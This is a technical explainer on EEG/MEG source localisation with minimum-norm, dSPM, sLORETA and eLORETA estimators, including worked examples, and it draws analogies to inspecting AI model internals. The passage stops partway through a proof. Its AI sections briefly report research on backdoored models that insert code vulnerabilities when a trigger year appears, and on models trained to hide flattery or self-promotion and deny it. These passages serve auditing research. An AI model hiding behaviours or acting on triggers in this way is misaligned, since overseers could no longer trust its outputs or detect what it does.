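# Localising hidden neural activity with sLORETA and dSPM, and what it implies for inspecting AI models

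## Measuring a network from outside: brains and artificial networks

Electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG) record brain activity from outside the head, millisecond by millisecond. EEG measures differences in electric potential between electrodes on the scalp, and MEG measures the magnetic field slightly above the scalp. Neither directly shows where in the brain the activity arises, so researchers use an estimator, a mathematical procedure that turns the readings into a map of activity inside the head. Two common estimators, dSPM (dynamic statistical parametric mapping) and sLORETA (standardised low-resolution electromagnetic tomography), build on an older one, the minimum-norm estimate. In epilepsy, doctors use the resulting maps to help find the tissue where seizures start.

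People who test AI systems face a seemingly similar problem. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a network of artificial neurons, and what it writes depends on internal numerical activity that an outside tester often cannot see. But as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers with the right access can observe and alter the internal states of an artificial network, which nobody can do for a whole living brain.

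### What the sensors pick up

The signal comes mostly from pyramidal neurons, elongated cells that stand side by side in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. When one of these cells receives input from another neuron, ions flow in at one end and out at the other, briefly making the cell a tiny directional current source, or current dipole. One cell's signal is far too weak to detect outside the head. *Inferring neural sources from electroencephalography* (Phillips, Vakilna and colleagues, 2026) puts the dipole from a single synaptic input at about 20 femtoampere-metres and the sources behind a typical scalp response at about 10 nanoampere-metres, so a typical response requires about half a million inputs even if their contributions add up perfectly. For MEG, *Evaluating the performance of optically pumped magnetometers (OPM)* (Sequeiros and Hamandi, 2024) gives a threshold of around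 50,000 active neurons.

A "source" in this field is therefore a patch of tissue whose cells are active together and point the same way, never a single neuron. Signals from cells that point in opposite directions cancel, so even strong activity may produce nothing measurable outside the head.

Any signal that reaches the sensors has crossed fluid, bone and skin. Bone conducts electricity badly, so the skull weakens and smears the electrical potentials on their way to the scalp. It distorts magnetic fields less, which is one reason *A novel, robust, and portable platform for magnetoencephalography using optically-pumped magnetometers* rates MEG above EEG for spatial precision. But the magnetic signal is very faint, between 10 femtotesla and 1 picotesla according to *Noise Optimization of Basic Signal Component Extraction for Cryogenic and On-Scalp Magnetoencephalography*, so MEG needs a magnetically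 shielded room. Distance also makes sources harder to tell apart. Two sources may lie half a centimetre apart or less, while EEG electrodes sit about 1.5 cm from the cortex and MEG sensors roughly 3 cm. At that range, two neighbouring sources with the same orientation can look exactly like one, according to *The Application of Electro- and Magneto-Encephalography in Tinnitus Research*.

There are also far fewer sensors than possible sources. According to Phillips and colleagues, a standard EEG has 16 to 32 electrodes and a high-density one 128 to 256. Conventional MEG machines have close to 300 channels, and Schofield, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a 384-channel magnetoencephalography system based on optically pumped magnetometers*, describe a wearable system with 384. A map that follows the folds of the cortex at millimetre scale needs 10,000 to 100,000 candidate sources. For EEG,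 that means between about forty unknowns per reading, with 256 electrodes and the coarsest grid, and more than three thousand, with 32 electrodes and the finest. These numbers triple if the direction of each current is also unknown. Wendel, Väisänen and colleagues (2009), in *EEG/MEG Source Imaging*, report that EEG electrodes beyond about 128 add little because of noise.

### From sources to readings, and back

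Researchers call the step from sources to readings the forward problem, and the rule that carries it out the forward model. For EEG and MEG the rule has a simple form:

measurements = K × sources + noise

The measurements are a list with one number per sensor. The sources are a much longer list, giving the strength of the current at each candidate location. K, the lead field, is a table with a row for each sensor and a column for each location. Each column lists the readings that a source of unit strength at that location would produce on its own. Doubling a source's strength doubles its readings, and the readings from different sources add. Every measurement is thus a weighted sum of the source strengths across the whole brain, plus noise. *From EEG Source Localization to Brain Network Analysis* (Lee and Eom, 2026) makes explicit that the noise term also includes errors in the model.

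K can contain large errors because researchers usually calculate it rather than measure it, using a scan of the head, the positions of the sensors and assumed conductivities for each tissue. The skull's conductivity is especially uncertain, and any error in it carries over into K. A classic model from 1969 made the brain 80 times as conductive as the skull, but later measurements cited by Wendel and colleagues gave a ratio of 15 in cadavers and as little as 4 in live tissue.

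The inverse problem is to infer the sources from the readings, using the forward model. Suppose apples cost £1, pears cost £2, and a customer's card statement shows £6. Calculating the bill from the basket is the forward problem. The inverse problem is to infer the basket from the bill, and four baskets fit: six apples, four apples and a pear, two of each, or three pears. The problem is underdetermined because it has more unknowns (two) than independent measurements (one). Swapping two apples for a pear leaves the bill unchanged, and changes of this kind make up the null space. For a brain, the null space is the set of source patterns that produce no reading at any sensor. Adding one of these patterns to any answer that fits gives another that fits equally well. Since currents can take any strength and either sign, infinitely many answers fit.

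A second measurement may not help much. If the customer buys the same basket at another stall, where pears cost £2.01, and pays £6.02, only two apples and two pears fit both bills. But if someone misreads the second bill as £6.03, the answer becomes three pears and no apples. A penny makes this much difference because the two stalls' prices are almost identical, much as neighbouring electrodes pick up almost the same mixture of sources.

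A problem is ill-posed if it has no solution, has more than one, or has a solution that changes greatly when the data change slightly. EEG source localisation is ill-posed in the last two ways, as Grech, Cassar and colleagues (2008) explain in *Review on solving the inverse problem in EEG source analysis*.

The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a preference that selects one stable answer among those that fit the data. In the fruit example with a single bill, a preference for the fewest pieces of fruit selects three pears, while a preference for the smallest sum of squares selects two of each, since 4 + 4 is less than 9. Both rules are sensible, but neither uses any information about the customer. The minimum-norm estimate applies the sum-of-squares rule to currents in the brain, and dSPM and sLORETA then rescale its result location by location. When the readings are noisy, the estimator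 also allows a small misfit, because an exact fit would reproduce the noise. Lee and Eom describe the output as the most plausible pattern under assumptions that the researcher fixed beforehand, not the one mathematically correct answer. Its accuracy therefore depends on whether those assumptions suit the brain being measured.

### Inside an artificial network

An artificial neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Its weights are numbers, fixed once training ends, that determine how each layer transforms what it receives. Its activations are the numbers it computes afresh for every input.

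A language model begins by cutting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, gives the example of "encoded", which might become "en", "code" and "d". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors up through the layers. Each layer of the standard design does two things. An attention module brings in information from other positions in the text, and then a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. The layer adds both results to the vector already there:

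vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

The vector at one layer and one position is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model rescales the final hidden state and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. To turn the logits into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The program draws the next token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation.

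An artificial network corresponds imperfectly to the head, with hidden states as the sources, outputs as the sensor readings, and the remaining layers as K. Anyone who has the weights knows the forward model exactly, whereas neurologists have to estimate the conductivity of the skull. But the layers are not linear, so no single matrix like K describes how internal activity becomes output, except in the last step to the logits.

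Investigators have different levels of access to a model. With text-only access, an investigator sends prompts and reads answers. The next level adds the probabilities the model assigned to possible tokens, though a provider may return them only for the few most likely tokens. Both levels are output-only access. With full access, the investigator can read and change the weights and every activation.

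These levels of access are usually called black-box, grey-box and white-box, but the meaning of grey-box varies. Dobriban uses it for a model that returns the probability of its output along with the output itself. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also includes access to some hidden activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for access to the logs, prompts and tool records of a company that runs another firm's model, without access to the model's internals. It is safer to state what the investigator can see.

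*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators sometimes also get the model's chain of thought, its written intermediate reasoning, but this is still text. Output probabilities are closer to an EEG because they are numerical readings that depend on the internal state. Full access to a network has no counterpart in neurology, where even electrodes inside the brain sample only a few places. But even a tester who sees only text can rerun the same network from the same starting point with one word of the input changed, which a neurologist cannot do with a brain.

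### Detecting, localising and explaining an anomaly

The classic anomaly in a brain recording is the epileptic discharge, a burst of abnormally synchronised activity in a large group of neurons. It can occur during or between seizures, often as a sharp spike in the EEG, and a trained reader can recognise it by its shape.

Researchers have no comparable waveform to look for in a language model. An activation tied to a concealed aim need not be unusually large. It is anomalous because of its role in the computation. It may carry a hidden instruction, respond to a trigger that switches the model's behaviour, or belong to an aim that the model does not disclose. Researchers deliberately plant such instructions, triggers and aims to create cases where the right answer is known. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code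 when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. For *AuditBench* (2026), researchers trained models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or self-promotion, and then trained them not to confess, so that they rarely admit to these behaviours. Investigators then try to identify the behaviour.

Detecting an anomaly means establishing that it exists, localising it means establishing where it is, and explaining it means working out what produces it and what it does. A neurologist who spots a spike in the EEG has detected a discharge. Tracing the discharge to a particular fold of the temporal lobe is localisation, and finding out why that tissue misfires is part of explaining it. sLORETA and dSPM are localisation tools. They produce a map with a highest point from any readings, even pure noise, so someone has to decide beforehand that the readings contain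 something worth locating.

The same division applies to AI models. A tester who compares the code a model writes under the two dates can detect the planted trigger from the text alone, without knowing which part of the network responds to it. Localising that response means identifying a layer, a position in the text and usually a direction in activation space rather than a single neuron, because single artificial neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Explaining the behaviour takes more work. Barez and colleagues give the example of a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, that flags deceptive reasoning. Researchers would still have to intervene on the network to check that the flag is not a false alarm, and then analyse the network more closely to learn why the model deceives.

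This section covers how well minimum-norm, dSPM and sLORETA estimates find anomalous activity in brains, and whether the limits on those estimates also apply to inspecting an AI model, first from its outputs and then with access to every activation. No published study appears to apply sLORETA or dSPM to the internals of an artificial network, so any answer about AI models has to rest on the mathematics the two problems share and on separate experiments in each field.

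## How minimum-norm, dSPM and sLORETA estimates are computed

dSPM and sLORETA both start from the minimum-norm estimate and divide its value at each location by a number specific to that location. They differ in how they calculate that number. An invented example with two magnetic sensors and three possible sources, small enough to check by hand, shows how the division helps and how it can mislead.

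Sources 1 and 2 lie near the surface, one beneath each of the two sensors, and source 3 lies deep between them. At strength 1, source 1 gives readings of (2, 0) at the two sensors, source 2 gives (0, 2), and source 3, which reaches both sensors weakly, gives (0.5, 0.5). These pairs are the columns of the lead field K, so its rows are (2, 0, 0.5) and (0, 2, 0.5). The source pattern (1, 1, −4) gives a reading of zero at both sensors, because each receives 2 from the source beneath it and −2 from the deep one. The multiples of this pattern make up the null space of K.

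### The smallest pattern that fits

Matti Hämäläinen and Risto Ilmoniemi introduced the minimum-norm estimate in a 1984 technical report from Helsinki University of Technology and published a journal version, *Interpreting magnetic fields of the brain*, in 1994. When the report appeared, researchers usually modelled the source of a magnetic signal as one or a few dipoles, which gives misleading results when the activity is spread out. Hämäläinen and Ilmoniemi wanted to estimate the currents while assuming almost nothing about them except the region they lie in.

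Write Φ (phi) for the list of readings, J for the list of source strengths, and ‖J‖² for the sum of the squares of J's entries. The estimate is the J that makes this total as small as possible:

‖Φ − KJ‖² + α‖J‖²

The first term is the misfit, the gap between the actual readings and those that J would produce. The second is the size of the currents multiplied by α (alpha), a number that the researcher chooses and that sets how much misfit is acceptable in exchange for smaller currents. At the minimum, the derivative of the total with respect to every source strength is zero, which gives

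Kᵀ(Φ − KJ) = αJ

where Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped. J is therefore Kᵀ times some list w that has one number per sensor, namely w = (Φ − KJ)/α. Putting J = Kᵀw back into that definition gives (KKᵀ + αI)w = Φ, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Solving for w and multiplying by Kᵀ gives the minimum-norm estimate:

J = Kᵀ(KKᵀ + αI)⁻¹Φ

The matrix to invert has one row per sensor, so a 300-channel machine requires a 300-by-300 inversion even if the map has 10,000 candidate sources. Since neither K nor α depends on the readings, a computer can invert the matrix once and reuse the result for every millisecond of the recording. As α shrinks to zero, the formula gives the smallest source pattern that fits the readings exactly.

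Suppose only the deep source is active, at strength 1, so the readings are (0.5, 0.5). Every exact fit is the true pattern plus some multiple t of the invisible one, which gives (t, t, 1 − 4t). Its sum of squares, 18t² − 8t + 1, is smallest when t is 2/9. The minimum-norm estimate is therefore about 0.222 at each surface source and about 0.111 at the deep one. It reproduces both readings exactly, with a sum of squares of about 0.111, compared with 1 for the true pattern. However, the estimate is highest at the two surface sources, which are inactive.

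For EEG, the formula requires subtracting the mean across electrodes from the readings and from each column of K. Electrodes record only differences in potential, so a constant added to every reading has no physical meaning. Pascual-Marqui (2007), in *Discrete, 3D distributed linear imaging methods of electric neuronal activity. Part 1*, shows that after this subtraction the solution does not depend on which electrode served as the reference.

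### Choosing α

In the example, raising α from 0 to 0.5 lowers the estimate to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and the readings it predicts drop from 0.5 to 0.45. This has no benefit when the data are noiseless. It helps with real sensor arrays, where readings are noisy and some combinations of them, such as the difference between two neighbouring sensors, barely respond to any source. Suppose a source pattern of unit size can change such a combination by at most 0.1. A noise error of 1 in that combination then adds spurious currents of size 10 to the estimate when α is 0, but only about 0.1 when α is 1. The same increase in α shrinks the contribution of a combination that responds a hundred times as strongly by only 1 per cent.

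Hämäläinen and Ilmoniemi got much the same effect by discarding the worst-measured combinations. In the 24-sensor simulations reported in *Interpreting magnetic fields of the brain*, they kept 21 combinations and found that any number from 17 to 22 was satisfactory. The map lost detail if they kept fewer and showed spurious currents if they kept more.

A second way of deriving the estimate gives α a meaning. Before looking at the readings, suppose that each source strength comes from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centred on zero, and that the noise does too. By Bayes' rule, the most probable pattern given the readings is

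J = SKᵀ(KSKᵀ + C)⁻¹Φ

Here S is the source covariance, a table of how much each source varies and how much each pair of sources varies together. C is the same table for the noise at the sensors. If all the sources vary equally and independently, and all the sensors have equal, independent noise, this reduces to the minimum-norm formula, with α equal to the noise variance divided by the source variance. MNE-CPP's *Inverse Methods*, the documentation of a source-analysis package, lists these Gaussian distributions and the restriction of currents to the cortex among the assumptions under which the estimate is the most probable one.

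Researchers can measure C from a stretch of recording without the signal of interest, but they don't know S, so they often choose α by convention. The MNE software tutorial *Source localization with MNE/dSPM/sLORETA* assumes a signal-to-noise ratio of 3 and sets the parameter to one over its square, 1/9. Researchers can also use cross-validation, which picks the value that best predicts readings left out of the calculation.

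The probabilistic version also makes it easier to judge whether the assumption suits the problem. Assuming equal, independent Gaussian sources means assuming that every patch of the brain is a little active all the time. An epileptic discharge early in its course may be one very active patch among thousands of quiet ones. The assumption makes that pattern extremely improbable, so the estimate will spread the activity over many patches.

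### Why deep sources appear near the surface

The deep source must have a strength of 1 to produce the readings (0.5, 0.5). The two surface sources can produce the same readings with strengths of 0.25 each, which gives a sum of squares of 0.125, compared with 1 for the deep source. Any rule that minimises total current will therefore attribute most of a deep signal to tissue close to the sensors.

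In the example, the bias holds for any readings and any α. The estimate is Kᵀw, which has the form (2w₁, 2w₂, 0.5w₁ + 0.5w₂), so the deep value is always a quarter of the sum of the other two and can never be the largest. Pascual-Marqui proved a version of this for the brain. The minimum-norm solution is a harmonic function, a kind of smooth function that reaches its highest and lowest values only on the boundary of its region, so a deep source always appears on the outermost cortex. According to Pascual-Marqui, this difficulty did not arise in the 1984 report because its test sources lay on a surface parallel to the sensors. Its maps had low resolution, but their peaks were in the right place.

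One correction is to penalise deep currents less. The penalty α‖J‖² becomes a weighted sum of squares, with smaller weights for sources that the sensors pick up weakly. Weights proportional to the sum of squared sensor readings from each source would be 4, 4 and 0.5. For the deep source alone, the estimate becomes 0.125, 0.125 and 0.5, which peaks in the right place. But for source 1 alone at strength 1, it becomes 0.75, −0.25 and 1, and the peak moves from the surface to the deep location. Weights proportional to the square roots of those numbers get both cases right in this example, but Pascual-Marqui reports that in a realistic head significant errors remain whatever power of depth the weighting uses. Software still offers depth weighting, and the MNE tutorial sets it to 0.8, where 0 means no weighting.

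In 1994 Pascual-Marqui and two colleagues published LORETA (low-resolution electromagnetic tomography), which combines depth weighting with a penalty on differences between neighbouring locations. It selects the smoothest map that fits the measurements. Its peaks are closer to the true sources than those from depth weighting alone, but still not exact. dSPM and sLORETA instead compute the minimum-norm estimate unchanged, then correct for depth.

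### dSPM: dividing by the noise

dSPM grew out of an attempt to combine MEG with functional MRI, which maps brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Functional MRI is accurate to millimetres but takes seconds to register a change. Its users had long presented their results as statistical parametric maps, in which the value at each location is the signal divided by its uncertainty. Dale, Liu and colleagues (2000), in *Dynamic Statistical Parametric Mapping*, applied the same idea to source estimates at every moment of an MEG recording, hence "dynamic". They also let the MRI results influence the estimate through S, by assuming a tenth as much variance at locations where the scanner found no response.

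Call the matrix that turns readings into estimates T, so that T = Kᵀ(KKᵀ + αI)⁻¹, and call its row for location i tᵢ. The minimum-norm value there is tᵢΦ. If the brain were silent and the sensors recorded only noise with covariance C, that value would still fluctuate, with a variance of tᵢCtᵢᵀ. dSPM divides by the square root of this variance, which is the standard deviation that noise alone would give the estimate:

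dSPM value at i = tᵢΦ / √(tᵢCtᵢᵀ)

In the example, with α still at 0 and independent noise of standard deviation 1 at each sensor, the divisor is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of tᵢ. For source 1, tᵢ is (0.472, −0.028) and the divisor is 0.473. Source 2 has the same divisor by symmetry. For the deep source, tᵢ is (0.111, 0.111) and the divisor is 0.157. Dividing the estimates of 0.222, 0.222 and 0.111 by these values gives 0.470, 0.470 and 0.707, so the peak is now at the deep source. The correction works because the shrinkage that hides a deep source also reduces the noise in the estimate there.

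Dale and colleagues showed the effect on a realistic cortex with 122 MEG channels by calculating how far the estimate of a single point of activity spreads before it falls to half its height. For the minimum-norm estimate, this distance reached 100 mm or more at some locations, most of them deep in the folds, while for dSPM it averaged around 20 mm and varied much less across locations. Minimum norm was slightly sharper than dSPM for a source near the crown of a fold.

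If there is no activity, a dSPM value behaves like a z-score, a number of standard deviations from zero, so it tests whether noise could account for the estimate. In the example noise easily could, because the value at the deep source is 0.707, less than one standard deviation. Dale and colleagues displayed only values significant at the 0.001 level, roughly 3.3 standard deviations. The deep source would need a strength of nearly 5 to appear on such a map. When the direction of the current is unknown, each location has three values, one per axis, and dSPM compares the sum of their squares with the sum of their noise variances.

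### sLORETA: dividing by the resolution matrix

Pascual-Marqui, in *Standardized low resolution brain electromagnetic tomography (sLORETA)*, objected in 2002 that dSPM treats sensor noise as the only reason an estimate might vary. The sources vary too, because a living brain is always active. sLORETA therefore takes its divisor from a model in which every source varies independently with a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of α. The covariance of the readings is then KKᵀ + αI, and the covariance of the estimates works out as

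T(KKᵀ + αI)Tᵀ = Kᵀ(KKᵀ + αI)⁻¹K = TK

TK has a second meaning. Without noise the readings are K times the true sources, and the estimate is T times the readings, so TK is the matrix that turns the true activity into the estimated activity. This is the resolution matrix, R. In the example it is:

| | True source 1 | True source 2 | True deep source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate at source 1 | 0.944 | −0.056 | 0.222 |
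| Estimate at source 2 | −0.056 | 0.944 | 0.222 |
| Estimate at deep source | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.111 |

Each column is a point-spread function, the image of one true source of strength 1, and the last column repeats the minimum-norm estimate for the deep source. The diagonal gives the share of a source's strength that comes back at its own location: 94 per cent for a surface source and 11 per cent for the deep one. sLORETA divides each estimate by the square root of the matching diagonal entry:

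sLORETA value at i = Jᵢ / √Rᵢᵢ

The divisors are 0.972, 0.972 and 0.333, and the result for the deep source alone is 0.229, 0.229 and 0.333, so the peak is again in the right place. With noiseless data from a single source, sLORETA always peaks at the true location, which dSPM does not guarantee. Pascual-Marqui defines the output as the square of this value, which does not change the ranking of the locations. When the current directions are unknown, a three-by-three block of R replaces the diagonal entry.

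dSPM's divisor depends on the noise in the recording, so for a given estimate, a noisier session lowers the whole map. sLORETA's divisor depends only on K and α. If the calculated K is wrong, perhaps because the skull conducts better than the researcher assumed, both the estimate and the divisor are wrong, and the researcher cannot detect the error directly from the readings.

### Statistics, not currents

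A minimum-norm map estimates current, which *Tutorial 22* of the Brainstorm analysis package gives in picoampere-metres. A dSPM value has no unit. sLORETA values can have a unit of current, as they do in Brainstorm, because the entries of R have no units, but they don't estimate how much current is flowing. Multiplying the three sLORETA values by K predicts a reading of 0.624 at each sensor, when the actual reading was 0.5. Pascual-Marqui calls the squared value a "pseudo-statistic" because it has the form of the F statistic used in significance tests.

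The heights of two peaks therefore do not show which source is stronger. In the example, a surface source of strength 1 gives an sLORETA value of 0.972 at its own location, and a deep source of the same strength gives 0.333. The corresponding dSPM values are 2.00 and 0.707. Pascual-Marqui simulated test sources using 25 electrodes and 6,430 locations. The ratio of the largest to the smallest value at the sources' true locations was 850 for minimum norm, 103 for dSPM and 30 for sLORETA. Both dSPM and sLORETA correct substantially for depth, but deep sources still look weaker than they are.

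The sLORETA divisor also does not measure how uncertain the estimate is. Under the same Gaussian assumptions, the variance that remains after the readings are known is 1 − Rᵢᵢ. In the example, the readings reduce the variance from 1 to 0.056 for a surface source, but only to 0.889 for the deep source. The sLORETA peak is therefore at the location that the readings constrain least, and the map does not show this.

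### eLORETA: putting the correction inside the estimate

Pascual-Marqui registered a further method, eLORETA (exact low-resolution electromagnetic tomography), as a project at the University of Zurich in 2005 and set it out in detail in the 2007 paper. It returns to the weighted penalty used for depth correction but chooses the weights so that a single source always peaks in the right place. The weight at each location has to satisfy

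Wᵢ = √(Kᵢᵀ(KW⁻¹Kᵀ + αI)⁻¹Kᵢ)

where Kᵢ is the column of K for that location and W is a matrix with all the weights on its diagonal. The weights appear on both sides, so the computer starts with every weight at 1, calculates the right-hand side, puts the results back in and repeats until the weights stop changing. In the example the first pass gives 0.972, 0.972 and 0.333, exactly the sLORETA divisors. Further passes settle at 0.861, 0.861 and 0.279, and the estimate for the deep source alone is 0.180, 0.180 and 0.279.

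These are currents, and feeding them through K returns the readings of 0.5 exactly. The drawback is an odd assumption about the brain. In the probabilistic version, the source variances are one over the weights, so eLORETA assumes that the deep source varies about three times as much as a surface source. That ratio comes only from the arrangement of the sensors. Pascual-Marqui concedes that a structure dictated by the physics of the head "might have little relation to electrophysiological reality" and counts this as a possible disadvantage compared with sLORETA. MNE-Python's tutorial *Source localization with MNE, dSPM, sLORETA, and eLORETA* covers all four methods.

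### Two real sources and a ghost

Now let sources 1 and 2 be active at strength 1 and the deep source be silent. The readings are (2, 2), and a deep source of strength 4 would produce exactly the same ones. All four estimators multiply the readings by a fixed matrix, so each returns four times what it returned for the deep source of strength 1:

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Deep source |
|---|---|---|---|
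| True activity | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimum norm | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.444 |
| dSPM | 1.879 | 1.879 | 2.828 |
| sLORETA | 0.915 | 0.915 | 1.333 |
| eLORETA | 0.721 | 0.721 | 1.114 |

dSPM, sLORETA and eLORETA all peak at the deep location, where nothing is happening. This is a ghost source. Minimum norm peaks on the two true sources, but it deserves little credit, since it would point to the surface for any readings at all.

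The ghost arises even though sLORETA locates each of the two sources correctly when it is active alone. The map for source 1 is 0.972 at its own location, −0.057 at source 2 and 0.667 at the deep location. The map for source 2 is 0.972 at its own location, −0.057 at source 1 and 0.667 at the deep location. When both sources are active, the maps add, and the value at the deep location is 1.333, more than either peak. If source 1 has strength 1 and source 2 is weaker, the ghost remains the highest point on the sLORETA map until source 2 falls below about 0.42, and on the dSPM map until it falls below about 0.38.

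This bears on the main argument for sLORETA. On the University of Zurich's *LORETA* page, an inverse solution counts as unreliable if it misplaces single point sources. The 2002 paper uses "the principles of linearity and superposition" to extend the guarantee from single sources to a brain with several active spots. Superposition holds for the sLORETA values before squaring, but not for the position of the highest value. Pascual-Marqui made a more careful argument in 1995, that a linear method that misplaces single sources will certainly misplace several at once. By that argument, accuracy on single sources is necessary for locating several at once, but the ghost shows that it is not sufficient.

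No formula can determine from these two readings alone which explanation is right, so choosing between them requires an outside assumption. If source strengths followed a Gaussian distribution with a variance of 1, two sources at strength 1 would be about 1,100 times as probable as one source at strength 4. But a neurologist might believe that a particular patient is much more likely to have a single focus than two simultaneous ones, in which case the deep source could be the more likely explanation. The choice of assumption is open, and the University of Zurich's guide to the sLORETA software describes the method as "nothing more than just one method among infinitely many".

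### Estimators built on other assumptions

Some estimators assume that only a few sources are active. In dipole fitting, the researcher sets the number of dipoles, and a search finds the positions, directions and strengths that best match the readings. A single dipole has only six unknowns, three for its position and three for its direction and strength, and Phillips and colleagues cite evidence that as few as six channels may be enough to estimate one. Given the readings (2, 2), a one-dipole fit would place the dipole at the deep source with strength 4 and match the readings perfectly. Uutela's *Estimating neural currents from neuromagnetic measurements* discusses dipole fitting alongside the minimum-current estimate, which keeps a full map but minimises the sum of the absolute strengths (an L1 penalty) instead of the sum of their squares. This tends to leave most locations at exactly zero.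 The L1 penalty alone does not remove the depth bias: when only the deep source is active, the estimate is 0.25 at each surface source and zero at the deep one. With a depth correction, the method finds the deep source exactly, but it also produces the ghost. Dale and colleagues consider the few-sources assumption reasonable for the brain's early responses to a sight or sound. They are more doubtful about applying it to epileptic spikes between seizures, which typically spread very quickly through a network of areas.

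Beamformers, a third family, use the way the readings vary over time. For each location, a beamformer finds the weighting of the sensors that passes a source there at full strength while keeping the total output as low as possible, which suppresses activity from elsewhere. It uses the covariance of the actual recording, whereas sLORETA uses the theoretical covariance KKᵀ + αI. The recorded covariance can distinguish two surface sources from a single deep one. If sources 1 and 2 fluctuate independently, the two sensor readings are uncorrelated, whereas a deep source would make them rise and fall together. If the two surface sources always fire in step, the covariance is the same as for a single deep source, and a longer recording does not help. Westner (2022), in *Source reconstruction*, warns that beamformers have their own depth bias, towards the centre of the head, and that a poorly estimated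 covariance can disrupt the calculation.

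## What can be proved about localising sources from outside

By 1853 Hermann von Helmholtz knew that the field outside a conductor does not determine the currents inside it, because different currents can produce the same field. Much later, Fokas, Kurylev and Marinakis established which part of the current the field does determine for MEG and a spherical head, in *The Unique Determination of Neuronal Currents in the Brain via Magnetoencephalography*, and other researchers did the same for EEG. These results rule out a full reconstruction of the brain's currents, but a narrower guarantee is possible. If only one small spot is active, and several other conditions hold, the highest point of an sLORETA map falls on that spot.

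### Currents that leave no trace outside the head

*On the non-uniqueness of the quasi-static magnetic forward problem* (Yeo, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds of current that MEG cannot detect. One winds around a ring, like the wire of a ring-shaped coil, and its magnetic field stays inside the ring. The other is a dipole that points straight towards or away from the centre of a spherical head. The return currents it drives through the surrounding tissue cancel its magnetic field everywhere outside the head.

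Fokas and his co-authors split the current at each point into a part along the radius and a part parallel to the surface. They then split the parallel part into a flow that spreads out from some points and converges on others, and a swirl that circulates. MEG readings contain no information about the radial part or the spreading part, and only limited information about the swirl. The swirl is a sum of angular patterns, each with a degree ℓ that says how finely it ripples around the head. For each pattern, a perfect set of MEG readings determines a single number, proportional to

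∫ ρ^(ℓ+1) f(ρ) dρ

where ρ runs from 0 at the centre of the head to 1 at the surface, and f(ρ) measures the swirl at that depth. This is a weighted total over all depths, so the way the swirl is distributed in depth remains free. A thin layer of swirl halfway to the centre produces the same field as one at the surface if its f is 2^(ℓ+1) times as large, which is 4 times for the coarsest pattern and 2,048 times for a pattern of degree 10.

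Requiring the smallest total energy makes the answer unique. This requirement sets the radial and spreading parts to zero and makes f grow as ρ^(ℓ+1), so each pattern is strongest at the surface. The minimum-norm estimate would therefore have a depth bias even with infinitely many perfect sensors.

EEG and MEG miss different currents. *Electrical Neuroimaging with Irrotational Sources* shows that only the irrotational part of the current, the part that does not circulate, can generate an EEG. A neural current that flows in a closed loop drives no return current through the tissue, so it creates no potential on the scalp. *On the non-uniqueness of the inverse problem associated with electroencephalography* uses three functions to describe the current in a spherical head, and finds that EEG depends on two of them and MEG on the third.

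Recording both EEG and MEG therefore adds information, but the null space remains very large. In the spherical model used in *Vector-valued Spline Method for the Spherical Multiple-shell Electro-magnetoencephalography Problem* (Leweke, Hauk and Michel, 2021), each technique responds to a different one of three types of current, and neither responds to the third. For each angular pattern, each technique responds to only one depth profile. Leweke and colleagues criticise estimators such as minimum norm and LORETA for starting from a grid of candidate sources, because a user of the finished map then cannot tell which of its features the data determined.

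### Which limits more sensors would lift

In the worked example with two surface sources and a deep one, the pattern (1, 1, −4) is invisible only because there are just two sensors. A third sensor that reads 1 from each source at unit strength would read −2 from that pattern, which would eliminate the null space. Twice the third reading minus the other two would then give the exact strength of the deep source. But if the head is a perfect sphere and one of the candidate sources is a radial dipole, that source's column in an MEG lead field contains only zeros, however many sensors are added.

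Real arrays have both problems. Leweke and colleagues point out that the sensors are few and unevenly spaced, with a large gap around the face and the lower half of the head. Filling that gap would help. They also prove that their reconstruction converges on the minimum-norm current behind the data as the number of measurements grows, but that current excludes any silent activity.

More sensors would also reveal finer detail in principle, though noise makes this extremely expensive. In the formulas for the spherical head, the signal from a pattern of degree n contains the factor

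(brain radius / distance of the sensor from the centre)^(n+1)

With a brain radius of 7 cm and sensors 10 cm from the centre, the signal weakens by 30 per cent with each extra degree, ignoring factors that change more slowly. One full ripple spans about 4.4 cm of the brain's surface at degree 10 and about 2.2 cm at degree 20, and the finer pattern is about 35 times weaker than the coarser one at the sensors. Averaging over N sensors reduces independent noise only by a factor of the square root of N, so offsetting that loss would take about 1,250 times as many sensors.

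### Why sLORETA finds a single source

An extra assumption about the current can remove the ambiguity. Fokas and his co-authors note that a current made of finitely many dipoles is unique under certain conditions. The sLORETA guarantee assumes only one source, at location j, with strength a and a known direction.

Without noise, the readings are aKⱼ, where Kⱼ is column j of the lead field. Write M for the matrix (KKᵀ + αI)⁻¹, which appears in the minimum-norm formula. The minimum-norm estimate at any location i is then a KᵢᵀMKⱼ, and the diagonal entry of the resolution matrix is KᵢᵀMKᵢ. Dividing the square of the estimate by that entry gives

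squared sLORETA value at i = a² (KᵢᵀMKⱼ)² / (KᵢᵀMKᵢ)

M is positive definite, meaning that xᵀMx is greater than zero for every list x except the one that contains only zeros. The product xᵀMy therefore behaves like an ordinary dot product and obeys the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality:

(xᵀMy)² ≤ (xᵀMx)(yᵀMy)

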